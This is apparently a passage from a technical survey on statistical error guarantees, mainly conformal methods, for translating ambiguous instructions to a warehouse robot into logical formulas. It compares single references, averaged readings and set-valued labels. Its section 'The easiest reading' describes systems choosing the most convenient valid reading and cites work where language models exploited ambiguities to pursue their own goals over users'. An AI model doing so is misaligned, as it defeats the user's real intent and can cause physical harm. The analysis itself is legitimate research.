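The main argument for a single reference is that others can check the result. Two teams with the same dataset and outputs can test each formula for equivalence to the reference and should get the same error count, without debating which readings are reasonable. However, Wang and colleagues' checker handles only reordered terms and a few standard rewritings, so it could mark an unusual but equivalent formula as wrong.

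Many instructions, such as "Never pick up crate 8" from Sundarsingh and colleagues' dataset, have only one sensible reading. Fushimi and colleagues criticise systems that return a single formula, but accept that this works when the intended formalization is unique.

For ambiguous instructions, the builder can choose a convention and announce it. For example, the warehouse manual's rule about closing conditions makes the local formula the reference for the A/B/C instruction. Suppose the manual adds that a condition at the start of a command applies to the whole command. A supervisor who knows this rule and wants the robot to avoid A on every route can type "While avoiding A, reach B or reach C within 10 seconds". The guarantee is then useful to her because she can predict which formula counts as correct.

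This works only if the annotators apply the rule consistently and the users know it. The 114 conflicting strings show that the NL2TL references fail the first condition, despite the guidance and cross-checking. Sundarsingh and colleagues may well have labelled their data consistently, but they based their choice on the task they had in mind, which gives users no rule to look up. The calibration instructions should also come from people who know the convention, because they will word their commands differently from people who don't.

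A builder can test whether users have adopted the convention by estimating d. The builder takes a random sample of real instructions and asks the people who typed them about a behaviour on which the possible readings differ, such as a trip to B through A. If none of 200 users disagrees with the reference, d is probably below 1.5 percent, and a 5 percent bound on error against the reference supports a bound of about 6.5 percent against what users meant. If 20 disagree, the estimate of d is 10 percent, twice the error rate that the original bound allows.

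## Guarantees that average over readings

With a single reference, the A/B/C instruction has the same correct formula no matter who types it. A guarantee that averages over readings instead treats the intended reading as random, so the correct formula can vary. The probability of each reading is its *plausibility*. If the local reading has a plausibility of 60 percent and the global one 40 percent, a translator that returns the local formula has a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

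The *average-reading risk* is the probability that the system accepts a formula and the drawn reading calls for a different one. Each accepted formula therefore has a loss of 1 minus the plausibility of its reading, which is 0.4 for the local formula and 0.6 for the global one. Abstaining still has a loss of 0. Conformal risk control allows fractional losses, so the builder can add up the losses of the accepted cases instead of counting errors:

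(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 calibration cases and a 5 percent budget, the limit is still 9, but it now allows 22 local formulas whose instructions split 60/40.

The plausibility weights for the readings usually come from annotators, and forcing annotators to choose can distort these weights. The bound holds only for users whose intended readings follow the same weights.

### Why majority votes give too little coverage

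Most datasets replace the annotators' split with the majority answer. Suppose all 199 calibration instructions split 60/40 for the local reading, and the translator gives every local formula a score of 0.1 and every global formula a score of 0.7. The majority answer is always local, so all 199 calibration scores are 0.1, and so is the threshold. For a new instruction, the system returns a set containing only the local formula. This set always contains the majority answer, but contains the reading the user meant 60 percent of the time.

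If the builder instead draws one reading per instruction according to the plausibilities, about 80 of the 199 scores will be 0.7. At a 95 percent target, the threshold rises to 0.7, and the system returns both formulas.

Stutz and colleagues measured the shortfall on 1,949 dermatology cases, each with up to six photographs. For each case, several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered plausible, out of 419 possible conditions. The researchers gave first place a weight of 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on, with tied conditions sharing the weight for their place. They added up all the dermatologists' weights for each condition and rescaled the totals to sum to 1.

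They first calibrated on the condition with the highest weight in each case. The target was 73 percent coverage (the abstract gives 72), close to how often the classifier's top three guesses included that condition. The sets covered only 62 percent of the plausibility on average, about 10 points below the target. Calibrating on the full plausibilities closed the gap, but the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. The extra conditions can matter, since in one case the smaller set missed melanoma, which experts had listed.

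These figures measure agreement with dermatologists. Confirming the patients' actual conditions would often have required invasive tests. Stutz and colleagues argue that without true labels, coverage of the experts' combined opinion is the best one can hope for. A robot builder can get true labels more easily, because users can say what they meant.

### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

Stutz and colleagues call their method *Monte Carlo conformal prediction*, after the general name for methods that rely on random draws. It has four steps:

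1. For each of the n calibration instructions, draw m readings at random according to their plausibilities.
2. Compute the score of the formula for each drawn reading.
3. Sort all m × n scores from lowest to highest, and take as the threshold the score in position (1 − α) × m × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new instruction, return every formula whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 199, a 95 percent target and ten draws per instruction, the threshold is the 1,900th lowest of 1,990 scores.

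Drawing one reading at random for each instruction gives ordinary conformal prediction. The calibration cases and the new case are all instructions with randomly drawn readings, so they are exchangeable and coverage is at least 1 − α. However, the threshold depends on which readings happen to be drawn. Drawing ten readings per instruction makes the threshold more stable, but the usual proof no longer applies, because each calibration instruction now appears ten times and the new one only once.

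Stutz and colleagues therefore give a different proof, based on *p-values*. Each round draws one reading for each calibration instruction. A candidate formula's p-value in that round is the share of the 200 scores (the 199 calibration scores and the candidate's) that are at least as high as the candidate's. A low p-value means that the formula fits unusually badly. The p-value of the formula the user meant is 5 percent or less at most 5 percent of the time. Ten rounds give each candidate ten p-values, and the algorithm in effect returns every formula whose average p-value is above α.

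Averaging valid p-values can raise the error rate. Suppose that one time in ten, the first p-value is a random number between 0 and 0.1, and the second is 0.1 minus the first. The rest of the time, both are above 0.1. Each p-value is 0.05 or less only 5 percent of the time, as it should be, but their average is exactly 0.05 one time in ten. A classical theorem shows that averaging can at most double the error rate. Stutz and colleagues therefore prove coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 90 percent when the target is 95 percent. In their experiments, coverage was close to 1 − α.

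### Three ways to recover the lost coverage

Stutz and colleagues offer a correction that uses an extra data split. The builder reserves some of the calibration cases, draws one reading for each, and computes that reading's average p-value against the remaining cases. From these averages, the builder estimates how often a correct reading gets a low average and adjusts the cut-off. A safety margin allows for sampling error, and the proven coverage becomes (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that the margin is too small.

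Because of the margin, this correction requires many reserved cases. With r reserved cases, the margin is the square root of ln(2/δ)/(2r), which is about 16 percentage points for 100 cases and a δ of 1 percent. The method excludes a formula only if its corrected p-value, including the margin, is at most α, so with an α of 5 percent it would return every formula. It would need about 1,060 reserved cases before it could exclude any. The dermatology study could use fewer because its α was 27 percent.

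*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) replaces p-values with *e-values*, which are never negative and average at most 1 for the correct answer. A candidate's e-value is its score divided by the average of all the scores, including its own. A quantity with these properties reaches 20 at most 5 percent of the time, so excluding candidates with e-values of 20 or more gives at least 95 percent coverage. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, so averaging over ten draws doesn't weaken the guarantee.

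This method tends to return large sets. Gauthier and colleagues tested it on 857 images where at least two labels each received 10 percent or more of the annotators' votes. They aimed for 70 percent coverage and got about 90 percent, with larger sets than the p-value method returned. The method also depends heavily on the score. To be excluded at a 95 percent target, a formula must score at least 20 times the average. If the score is the share of repeated attempts that disagree with the formula, it can't exceed 1, so no formula can be excluded unless the average is 0.05 or less.

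Gauthier and colleagues describe why the p-value method reaches 1 − α in practice as an open problem. The counting argument behind conformal risk control appears to answer it. If the new instruction also came with ten drawn readings, there would be 2,000 scores in 200 groups of ten. We can then choose the lowest threshold that leaves at most 100 of these scores above it. Because the instructions are exchangeable, the new group is equally likely to be any of the 200, so on average at most 5 percent of its scores lie above this threshold.

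The algorithm's threshold leaves at most 90 of the 1,990 known scores above it. Even if all ten new scores are also above it, that makes at most 100 of the 2,000, so the algorithm's threshold is at least as high as the imagined one. A higher threshold can only add formulas to the set. The user's reading is a draw like any of the ten, so the set misses it at most 5 percent of the time. Ten draws therefore give the same 95 percent guarantee as one, and a builder whose instructions and plausibilities are exchangeable needs neither the extra split nor e-values.

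### How many annotators each instruction needs

An average-reading guarantee needs only one draw per instruction, so a dataset with one label per instruction can support it, provided that each label comes from a random member of the population whose readings matter. If ten people vote on each instruction and the builder keeps only the winning answer, the dataset can't support the guarantee.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found a similar pattern when studying whether a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which adjusts all the confidence levels with a single number. The researchers fitted this number to majority votes in a simulated example where a third of the input classes split 70/30 between two labels. The average gap between confidence and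 accuracy fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percentage points when measured against the votes, but rose from 6.26 to 9.64 points when measured against individual labels, because fitting to the votes had made the classifier nearly certain about cases where 30 percent of people disagreed.

The next table shows the gap against individual labels on two real datasets, one of images with about 51 annotators per image and one of sentence pairs with 100 annotators per pair.

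| Labels used for the adjustment | Images (CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50) | Sentence pairs (ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 4.29 | 10.55 |
| One random annotation per case | 1.45 | 2.82 |
| All annotations | 1.51 | 3.22 |

Temperature scaling worked as well with one annotation per case as with all of them, but it fits only one number to thousands of cases, so random differences between annotators largely cancel out. A conformal threshold set from 199 cases is less stable, and extra annotations would help it more.

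Even a few annotations can be hard to get when the task needs specialists. In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) applied the method to galaxies that astronomers classify by the shape of their radio emission. Astronomers often disagree about the class, and they can't view a galaxy from another angle. The researchers estimated the plausibilities from several annotators' labels, and concluded that the difficulty of obtaining such labels severely limits the method for specialised classifications. They also found that set sizes correlated only weakly with uncertainty estimates from a Bayesian neural network. They suggest that the two measures capture different aspects of uncertainty, so a large set doesn't reliably indicate that other methods would also give high uncertainty.

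Adding annotators doesn't help if they all pick the same default class when unsure. That class will then get a high plausibility even though the annotators were guessing.

One label per instruction supports a bound on the average but doesn't show which instructions are ambiguous. To find those, the builder needs repeated labels on at least a sample.

### Predicting the split itself

A set containing both the local and the global formula is the same whether readers split 60/40 or 95/5. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, predict the split instead. Their method outputs a *credal set*, a set of possible distributions over the labels. For the A/B/C instruction, it might contain every split in which 45 to 75 percent of readers choose the local reading.

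Here the label of a calibration case is the annotators' whole distribution. The score measures the distance between this distribution and the model's prediction, and the threshold is set in the usual way. The credal set for a new case then contains that case's annotator distribution with probability at least 1 − α. Javanmardi and colleagues tested this on 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, using 500 for calibration and 500 for testing in each of ten runs. Average coverage met or exceeded the target.

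The guarantee covers the distribution that a panel of annotators would produce, which can differ from the wider population's. With 100 annotators the difference is usually small, but a panel of five can easily split 80/20 when the population splits 60/40. To guarantee coverage of the true distribution, the builder must assume a limit on this noise, and Javanmardi and colleagues say that choosing a suitable limit is generally an open problem. In their simulations, the sets covered the true distribution at the target rate in almost every setting, even with only one annotation per case, but fewer annotations made the sets larger.

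Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, turn such a region back into a set of labels by choosing the smallest set that has a probability of at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the region. If δ is 2.5 percent, the set needs both formulas when the local reading's share could be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent, but only the local formula when that share is at least 98 percent. The set contains the drawn reading with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), which is about 95 percent if α is also 2.5 percent.

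In most of their tests, these sets were smaller than those from an earlier method based on the same regions. But Caprio and colleagues note that the earlier method generally gives larger sets than Monte Carlo conformal prediction, and their experiments don't compare these sets directly with Monte Carlo ones. The main benefit of a region is therefore the extra information it gives about the split.

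A builder might use that information to drop unlikely readings. Suppose the system drops the global reading whenever every distribution in the region gives it a probability of at most 5 percent, and the regions have 95 percent coverage. The chance that the user meant the global reading and the system drops it is then at most 9.75 percent, according to a bound that Caprio and colleagues corrected after publication. The bound is higher than 5 percent because the true distribution may lie outside the region.

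### A floor under the error rate

If a system must always answer with one formula, ambiguity sets a minimum error rate. Suppose an instruction has several readings with plausibilities λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Returning the formula for reading j gives an error rate of 1 − λⱼ, so the best choice is the most plausible reading, with an error rate of 1 minus the highest plausibility. Averaged over all instructions, this is

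floor = average of (1 − highest plausibility)

If 20 percent of instructions split 60/40 between two readings and the rest are clear, the minimum error rate is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent. A translator that also misreads 3 percent of the clear instructions has an error rate of at least 10.4 percent. The 114 instruction strings with conflicting references in Wang and colleagues' benchmark also create a minimum error rate.

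A system with a budget below the floor has to abstain on some instructions. How many depends on how well its score separates ambiguous instructions from clear ones. Suppose a translator makes no mistakes of its own, always chooses the more plausible reading, and has a 5 percent budget. Ignoring the small correction for sample size, the ambiguous instructions it accepts can make up at most 12.5 percent of all inputs, because 0.125 × 0.4 is 5 percent. It can accept 92.5 percent of inputs if the score ranks every ambiguous instruction as more suspect than every clear one, but only 62.5 percent if the score is unrelated to ambiguity.

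More information about the situation can lower the floor on the error rate, but better language skills can't. For example, a 60/40 split between readings may combine two kinds of warehouse, one where everyone means the local reading and one where everyone means the global one. A translator given only the sentence will be wrong at least 40 percent of the time, while one that is also told the kind of warehouse can always be right. A reported floor therefore depends on what the annotators knew when they chose a reading, and it can be too high for a robot with more information.

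### When one error costs more than another

The average-reading risk counts all mismatches equally, although a pointless detour usually matters less than a trip through a forbidden area. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, account for such differences by using a rule from decision theory that chooses the output with the highest expected utility. To calculate an output's expected utility, multiply its value under each possible interpretation by that interpretation's probability, then add the results.

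Losses are easier to count in the robot example. Suppose that driving through A against the user's wishes has a loss of 10 and an unnecessary detour has a loss of 1. If the local reading has probability 0.6 and the global reading 0.4, the local formula has an expected loss of up to 0.4 × 10 = 4, reached if the robot drives through A. The global formula has an expected loss of at most 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the rule picks it even though the local reading is more plausible. A builder can also use these losses in the calibration rule after dividing them by 10 so that none exceeds 1.

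Daheim and Gurevych tested the averaging rule on tutoring, where teachers choose different strategies for the same student, and on peer review, where reviewers give the same paper different scores. They also tried a more cautious rule, which considers every strategy or score in a conformal set and chooses the output whose worst case is best. The cautious rule sometimes worsened results by favouring generic responses, and the averaging rule tended to do better.

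Averaging still needs sensible probabilities, which a language model may not supply. When Daheim and Gurevych asked Qwen3-14B to predict review scores without examples, it put nearly all the probability on one score, although human reviewers often disagree. A translator that did the same with the A/B/C instruction would give the global reading almost no weight, so even a penalty of 10 might not change its choice.

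### Users who always mean the less common reading

A system can have a low average risk and still never work for one group of users. Suppose every instruction has the A/B/C structure, and a tenth of the users always mean the global reading while the others always mean the local one. A translator that always returns the local formula has an average-reading risk of 10 percent, so it meets a 10 percent budget even though it gets every instruction from the minority wrong.

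The criterion even rewards this behaviour, because any attempt to serve the minority by guessing raises the overall error rate:

| How often the translator returns the global formula | Error rate, users who mean local | Error rate, users who mean global | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| One time in ten, at random | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

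The same plausibilities would arise if every user meant the global reading one time in ten. Everyone would then face the same 10 percent risk, which many people would find more acceptable. The bound is identical in both cases, so a builder can't use it to tell which one applies. Prediction sets have the same weakness. A set containing only the local formula meets a 90 percent target, and Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their sets may cover only some of the plausible labels.

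The usual reply is to calibrate each group of users separately, with its own calibration cases and threshold. The bound then holds within every group whose new cases are exchangeable with its calibration cases. For the minority in the example, every local formula would count as an error, no useful threshold would pass, and the system would abstain. Abstaining is safer than sending the robot through A, but these users still wouldn't have a working robot. To serve them, the translator has to take the user's group into account when it chooses a formula.

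Separate calibration needs much more data. To get 199 cases from a group that makes up a tenth of users, a builder who samples at random must collect about 1,990 instructions. If the builder collects only 199 in total, about 20 will come from the minority. That is enough to run the procedure with a 10 percent budget, which needs at least nine cases, but the result would be unreliable. Walls and colleagues quote a formula for how much the true coverage varies from one calibration set to another. At a 90 percent target, it gives a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points with 199 cases and 6.5 points with 19. With 19 cases, about one calibration set in twelve would give the group less than 80 percent coverage.

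For prediction sets, the builder can instead set a separate threshold for each type of reading. One threshold would come from calibration cases where the intended condition covered the whole task, and the other from cases where it covered only the last item. At a 90 percent target, at least 90 percent of the users who mean the global reading would get a set that includes the global formula, and the system wouldn't need to know who they are. Walls and colleagues considered a similar method for their galaxy classes but rejected it because it produces much larger sets from the same amount of data, and they had few labelled galaxies. For the robot, most sets would contain both formulas, so the system would need another way to choose between them.

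Calibration by group works only if the groups match the differences in meaning. A company can easily calibrate by site or job title, because it has those records. But if the users who mean the global reading are spread evenly across the sites, each site will still have a 10 percent risk, and the system will still fail those users.

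## Guarantees that accept any valid reading

A builder who doesn't want to weigh readings against each other can treat them all as correct. A *set-valued label* lists every formula that counts as correct for an instruction, so the label for the A/B/C instruction is {local, global}. An accepted formula is an error only if it is not equivalent to any formula in the set, and the *any-reading risk* is the probability that the system accepts such a formula. A translator can return either the local or the global formula without error, but it makes an error if it drops the avoidance requirement and lets the robot reach C through A.

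Conformal risk control still uses the rule (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, but k now counts the accepted formulas that match nothing in their label sets. The proof still holds because its conditions don't depend on how many formulas a label contains. The exchangeable units are now instructions paired with their label sets, so the method for making the sets must also stay the same. If grammar software lists the readings for the calibration set, the bound applies to the lists that the software would produce for new instructions, which might differ from the lists a panel of engineers would write.

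At a threshold of 0.30, the translator in the two-team example made 9 errors against the local references and 17 against the global ones. If the teams merge their references into sets, the error count k is 9, because the eight disputed formulas all follow the local reading and so count as correct. Accepting any reading in a set never produces more errors than checking against a single reference from each set, so the system can accept at least as many formulas.

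### Expanded admission

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission*, developed a similar guarantee for prediction sets, for tasks where many answers are acceptable but the dataset may record only one. For example, any of several Wikipedia articles can confirm that Michael Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon. Their method uses an *admission function*, a rule that determines from the input and the recorded answer whether a candidate is also acceptable. For robot instructions, such a rule might admit the global formula whenever the recorded formula is local and the condition comes at the end of the sentence.

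Calibration follows the ordinary procedure, except that it uses the lowest score of any admissible answer instead of the recorded answer's score. In the earlier example, where every instruction splits 60/40 and the local formula always has the lower score, the system returns only the local formula, as it did with majority votes. The returned set always contains an admissible formula, but it contains the one the user meant only 60 percent of the time.

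Each case's lowest score depends only on that case, so if the cases are exchangeable, their lowest scores are too. The new case's lowest score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it is, the returned set contains the formula with that score.

Fisch and colleagues also prove that the sets are on average no larger than ordinary ones. In their experiments they were much smaller. This table shows the average number of candidates returned at a 90 percent target:

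| Task | Ordinary calibration | Expanded admission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions from Wikipedia | 1,245.7 | 198.0 |
| Finding evidence for or against a claim | 13.8 | 4.0 |
| Finding a molecule with given properties | 429.8 | 84.1 |

With expanded admission, the sets contained an acceptable answer 90 percent of the time on all three tasks. The ordinary sets did so 98 or 99 percent of the time, because they had to be large enough to include one particular answer.

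### When only one member of the set is correct

In these tasks any admissible answer is good enough. By contrast, *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) studies sets with exactly one correct member, where nobody has recorded which one it is. For example, a shopper who buys one brand of milk reveals a favourite but not how the other brands rank, so many complete rankings fit the purchase and only one is the shopper's. The label {local, global} is also such a set if the supervisor had one reading in mind and the annotators couldn't tell which.

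Cauchois and colleagues prove that a method given only label sets, not the true labels, must return large sets to guarantee coverage of the true label. If it guarantees 95 percent coverage however the true label is chosen from each label set, then even the member it is least likely to include must be included at least 95 percent of the time, averaged over cases. For example, everyone in one warehouse might mean the local reading, while everyone in another means the global one. If every label set in both is {local, global}, the data are identical, so the method behaves the same way in both and must include each reading at least 95 percent of the time. When every instruction has two readings, the returned sets must therefore contain at least 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 formulas on average.

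They therefore settle for a weaker goal, that the returned set contains at least one member of the label set. Calibration again uses the lowest score in each label set, as in expanded admission. A builder could run the same program on the same dataset, get the same threshold, and report 95 percent coverage whether every member of the label set is correct or only one is. The returned set would contain a correct formula 95 percent of the time in the first case, but in the second that figure would only cover formulas that somebody could have meant.

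A translator that returns a single formula can't match two rival readings of an instruction. Without information about which reading users intend, a bound on errors against the intended reading therefore has to count every accepted ambiguous instruction as a possible error. In the two-team example, this adds back the eight disputed formulas and gives 17, the second team's count.

### How datasets list the valid readings

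The easiest way to build a set-valued label is to start from the readings and then write a sentence that fits them all. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) does this with templates for five kinds of ambiguity. Its dataset, AmP, pairs each ambiguous sentence with two logical formulas. For "The man saw the boy with the telescope", the man uses the telescope in one formula and the boy has it in the other. Three annotators chose a reading for each of 80 sentences and disagreed on 38, which suggests that both formulas are plausible for many of the sentences.

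Saparina and Lapata (2024) built *AMBROSIA*, a more realistic dataset of database questions. They call a question ambiguous if it maps to at least two queries that return different results on the given database. A language model generated 846 databases designed to support ambiguity. For example, a database might list writers and editors with their contract types. Annotators then wrote questions, such as a request for "writers and editors who have work-for-hire contracts". The closing phrase may apply to both groups or only to the editors, much like "while avoiding A". The dataset has 1,277 ambiguous questions, each with two or three queries and a plain-language interpretation of each query.

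Both datasets list the readings their designers planned for. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, look instead at choices that arise in the calculation. Suppose one film rents at $6 for two days and another at $6 for six days. Averaging the films' daily prices ($3 and $1) gives an "average rental price per day" of $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. Other questions don't specify whether to return all tied rows, or whether to count patients or their lab records. AMBROSIA's three categories (scope, attachment and vagueness) don't cover such choices.

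### Missing and spurious readings

A label set can omit a valid reading or include a spurious one. The effect of either mistake depends on how the builder uses the set. For the any-reading risk, an output is wrong if it fits no reading in the set, while for the *every-reading risk*, it is wrong if it fails even one. Adding a reading can therefore make a wrong output right under the first risk and a right output wrong under the second. The next table shows the verdicts on the robot's trips under label sets with and without mistakes. The spurious reading is "go through A", and bold marks the verdicts changed by a mistake in the label.

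| Trip | Readings in the label | Any-reading verdict | Every-reading verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To B through A | local, global | right | wrong |
| To B through A | global (local missing) | **wrong** | wrong |
| To B through A | local (global missing) | right | **right** |
| To C through A | local, global | wrong | wrong |
| To C through A | local, global, "go through A" | **right** | wrong |
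| To C, staying out of A | local, global | right | right |
| To C, staying out of A | local, global, "go through A" | right | **wrong** |

Omitting a valid reading can only raise the measured any-reading risk and lower the measured every-reading risk. Including an invalid reading can only lower the any-reading risk and raise the every-reading risk, as measured.

Missing readings had a large effect when Xu and colleagues rescored answers on BIRD, a standard benchmark with one reference query per question. They found 79 questions where changing one such choice gives a second valid reading with a different result. Four current models gave 316 answers to these questions, and 236 of them (75 percent) were wrong according to the reference query. But 99 of the 236 matched the second reading, so adding it to the labels cuts the any-reading error rate to 43 percent. The every-reading error rate rises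 from 75 to 100 percent, because no single query can return both results. The researchers picked these questions because the choice changes the result, so the effect on the benchmark as a whole is smaller.

Spurious readings are also common when software proposes the labels. Xu and colleagues had one language model write pairs of interpretations and two models review them. Two of the researchers then checked the 307 sets that had passed and kept 232. In most of the rejected sets, the wording already favoured one interpretation or a convention settled which one was meant.

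With an any-reading guarantee, missing readings make the system abstain more than it needs to, but the true risk stays within the bound. Spurious readings are more dangerous because real errors are counted as correct. If 3 percent of inputs lead to an accepted formula that matches only a spurious reading, a 5 percent bound allows a true any-reading risk of 8 percent. Fisch and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the admission function never accepts a wrong answer. They also sketch a correction for functions that sometimes do. It is based on how often the lowest-scoring admitted answer is really acceptable, because calibration uses only that answer's score.

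A builder should therefore be strict about which readings an any-reading label accepts. Accepting every reading that any annotator chose is especially risky, because annotators' mistakes accumulate as the panel grows, and the measured risk would fall even if the translator stayed the same.

### How many readings models recover

A model that can list every valid reading could help build these labels or show users the alternatives, but early results were very poor. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues checked whether both formulas appeared among a model's five most probable outputs. For most combinations of model and ambiguity type, they never both did, and the best result was 15 percent. On AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata told models that questions might be ambiguous and asked for a query for each interpretation. The best model, Llama 3-70B, found all the readings for 1.9 percent of the ambiguous questions.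 On questions with a closing phrase or similar modifier, 98 percent of Llama's correct queries applied the modifier to both items, which corresponds to the global reading of the A/B/C instruction.

Newer models do better but still miss most of the readings that the dataset lists. When Xu and colleagues used Saparina and Lapata's prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found every reading for 26 of 90 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions, and GPT-6 Sol did so for 18.

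The main problem seems to be that models don't report readings they could easily work out. Xu and colleagues wrote 204 sets of three requests that were identical except for one calculation choice. One request left the choice open, and each of the others specified one interpretation. The prompt asked for queries for any other supported interpretation. Even when a model answered both specific requests correctly, it often returned only one interpretation for the open request:

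| Model | Both interpretations returned, when it could compute both |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

Models cover more readings when they search for them in a separate step. Xu and colleagues had each model first list the interpretations and then answer each one in its own call. In a random sample of 111 of the open requests, this raised the number for which the model gave both interpretations from 64 to 78 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 47 to 62 for GPT-6 Sol.

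*Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses two prompts to find a second reading. The first asks the model for the most likely interpretation, and the second shows it that interpretation and asks for a different one. The software runs both resulting queries and keeps the second query only if the results differ. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this method found every correct result for 75.8 percent of AMBROSIA test questions, compared with 59.0 percent for a single prompt. About 70 percent of the test questions are clear, with only one reading to find.

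### The easiest reading

The main objection to the any-reading criterion is that it lets the system choose whichever reading is most convenient. Suppose the direct route to B takes the robot 12 metres through A, and the shortest route to either destination that avoids A is 20 metres. Both readings are in the label set, so a system that plans for each formula and keeps the shorter plan will send the robot through A. Its any-reading risk is zero, even if the supervisor wrote the instruction to keep the robot out of an oil spill in A.

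This would happen systematically. Every trip that satisfies the global formula also satisfies the local one, so the shortest route under the local formula is never longer than the shortest under the global one. Whenever the two readings lead to different routes, a system that minimises distance will choose the local one, and all the errors will affect users who wanted the robot to stay out of A. A language model could also make this kind of choice. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* cites work by Choi and colleagues in which language models exploited ambiguities, including the bracketing of logical statements, to pursue their own goals over the user's.

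The any-reading risk is still useful for measuring how often a translator misreads language, because it doesn't penalise the translator for failing to guess between legitimate readings. It is also the right criterion when the user has no preference, as with the articles about Michael Collins. But if the user meant one particular reading, the risk to that user is the any-reading risk plus the probability that the system accepts a valid formula the user didn't mean. Calibrating on set-valued labels doesn't measure this probability, which could be as high as 3.2 percent in the earlier example of users who read instructions differently from the labels.

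### Making the system state its interpretation

One reply is that the system may choose a reading as long as it shows which one. A supervisor who sees "Reach B by any route, or reach C while staying out of A" can stop the robot before it sets off. This works only if the statement matches the formula and the supervisor notices what the statement implies.

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, the two researchers behind AMBROSIA trained a small language model, Qwen3 4B, to produce *interpretation–answer pairs*. Given a question, the model reasons about possible meanings and then writes up to five pairs, each consisting of a precise rewording of the question and the answer to it. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and a reward reinforces the better ones. The reward depended on the question:

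- For an ambiguous question, it was the share of the recorded answers that the model found. A model that found one of two earned 0.5, and extra wrong answers cost nothing.
- For a clear question, it was the share of the model's answers that were correct. A model that gave the right answer and two others earned a third.

Training required only the set of correct answers for each question, with no examples of good interpretations. The trained model found every reading for 74.1 percent of AMBROSIA's ambiguous test questions, up from 3.8 percent before training. The next table compares it with an earlier two-stage system that writes interpretations and then translates them. Neither system was trained on the AmbiQT benchmark.

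| Benchmark | System | At least one reading found | Every reading found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMBROSIA | two-stage | 87.8% | 30.5% |
| AMBROSIA | interpretation–answer pairs | 92.4% | 74.1% |
| AmbiQT | two-stage | 88.0% | 30.0% |
| AmbiQT | interpretation–answer pairs | 84.7% | 49.1% |

On AmbiQT, the two-stage system does better than the other system when finding any one valid reading is enough, but it finds the full set far less often. A builder who chose a system by the first measure would pick the one that more often fails to give the user all the valid readings.

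The trained model also tends to offer too many readings. On a second task, answering questions in a conversation, only 40.7 percent of its answers to clear questions were correct, because it often treated those questions as ambiguous.

The reward never checked whether an interpretation matched its answer, so three annotators judged 92 pairs from AMBROSIA and 80 from the conversation task. They found the interpretation compatible with its answer in 91.7 and 90.0 percent of their judgements, respectively. In some failures, the interpretation was correct but the query didn't follow it. In others, the interpretation paraphrased the question without resolving the ambiguity. For the A/B/C instruction, a paraphrase such as "Go to B or C, avoiding A" would be useless, because the supervisor would assume it meant what she intended.

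Larger current models state their choices more accurately. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a judge model found that the stated interpretation matched the query in 99 to 100 percent of responses. But when a request left a choice open, the models told the user so only 38 to 70 percent of the time. Users who see only the chosen reading, even accurately stated, may not realize there was another.

A builder can extend the guarantee to the stated interpretation by also counting an accepted formula as an error when its interpretation doesn't match it. In the two-team example with merged labels, the system accepted 140 formulas with 9 errors. If one stated interpretation in twelve were wrong, spread evenly over the otherwise correct formulas, the builder would have to lower the threshold to 0.10 to meet the 5 percent error limit, and the system would accept only 60 formulas. If one in a hundred were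 wrong, the builder could set the threshold at 0.20, and the system would accept 110.

Software can avoid mismatches by using fixed rules to write the statement from the formula. Xu and colleagues did this for database queries, and their four models answered 96 to 100 percent of held-out BIRD questions correctly from these descriptions, compared with 49 to 74 percent from the original wording. But the descriptions spell out every join, tie and missing value, which is more than most users would want to read. For the robot, a short sentence about the one point of difference, such as "On the way to B, I may pass through A," would probably work better. The supervisor has to see that sentence before the robot moves, whereas a database can show both answers and let the user pick one afterwards.

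## Behaviour that satisfies every reading

If the robot takes a route that obeys the instruction on both readings, the supervisor doesn't have to check its interpretation. The trip to C that stays out of A is one such route, because it does what she asked whether she meant the local reading or the global one.

A correct formula admits exactly the intended behaviours, so no formula can be correct for two readings that admit different behaviours. A single behaviour can satisfy several readings, though, because it only has to be among those each one admits. "Right on every reading" is therefore a standard for the robot's behaviour, not for its formula.

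The *every-reading risk* is the probability that the system acts in a way that violates at least one valid reading. The calibration rule stays the same, except that k counts the cases where the system acts and its behaviour violates at least one formula in the label set. A program can count these cases by evaluating each formula on the finished route. If the label sets omit no valid reading, the bound holds whichever valid reading users mean. It applies equally to someone who always means the less common reading, provided she gives the same kinds of instructions, because any behaviour that violates her reading counts towards the risk.

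### Why the global formula covers both readings

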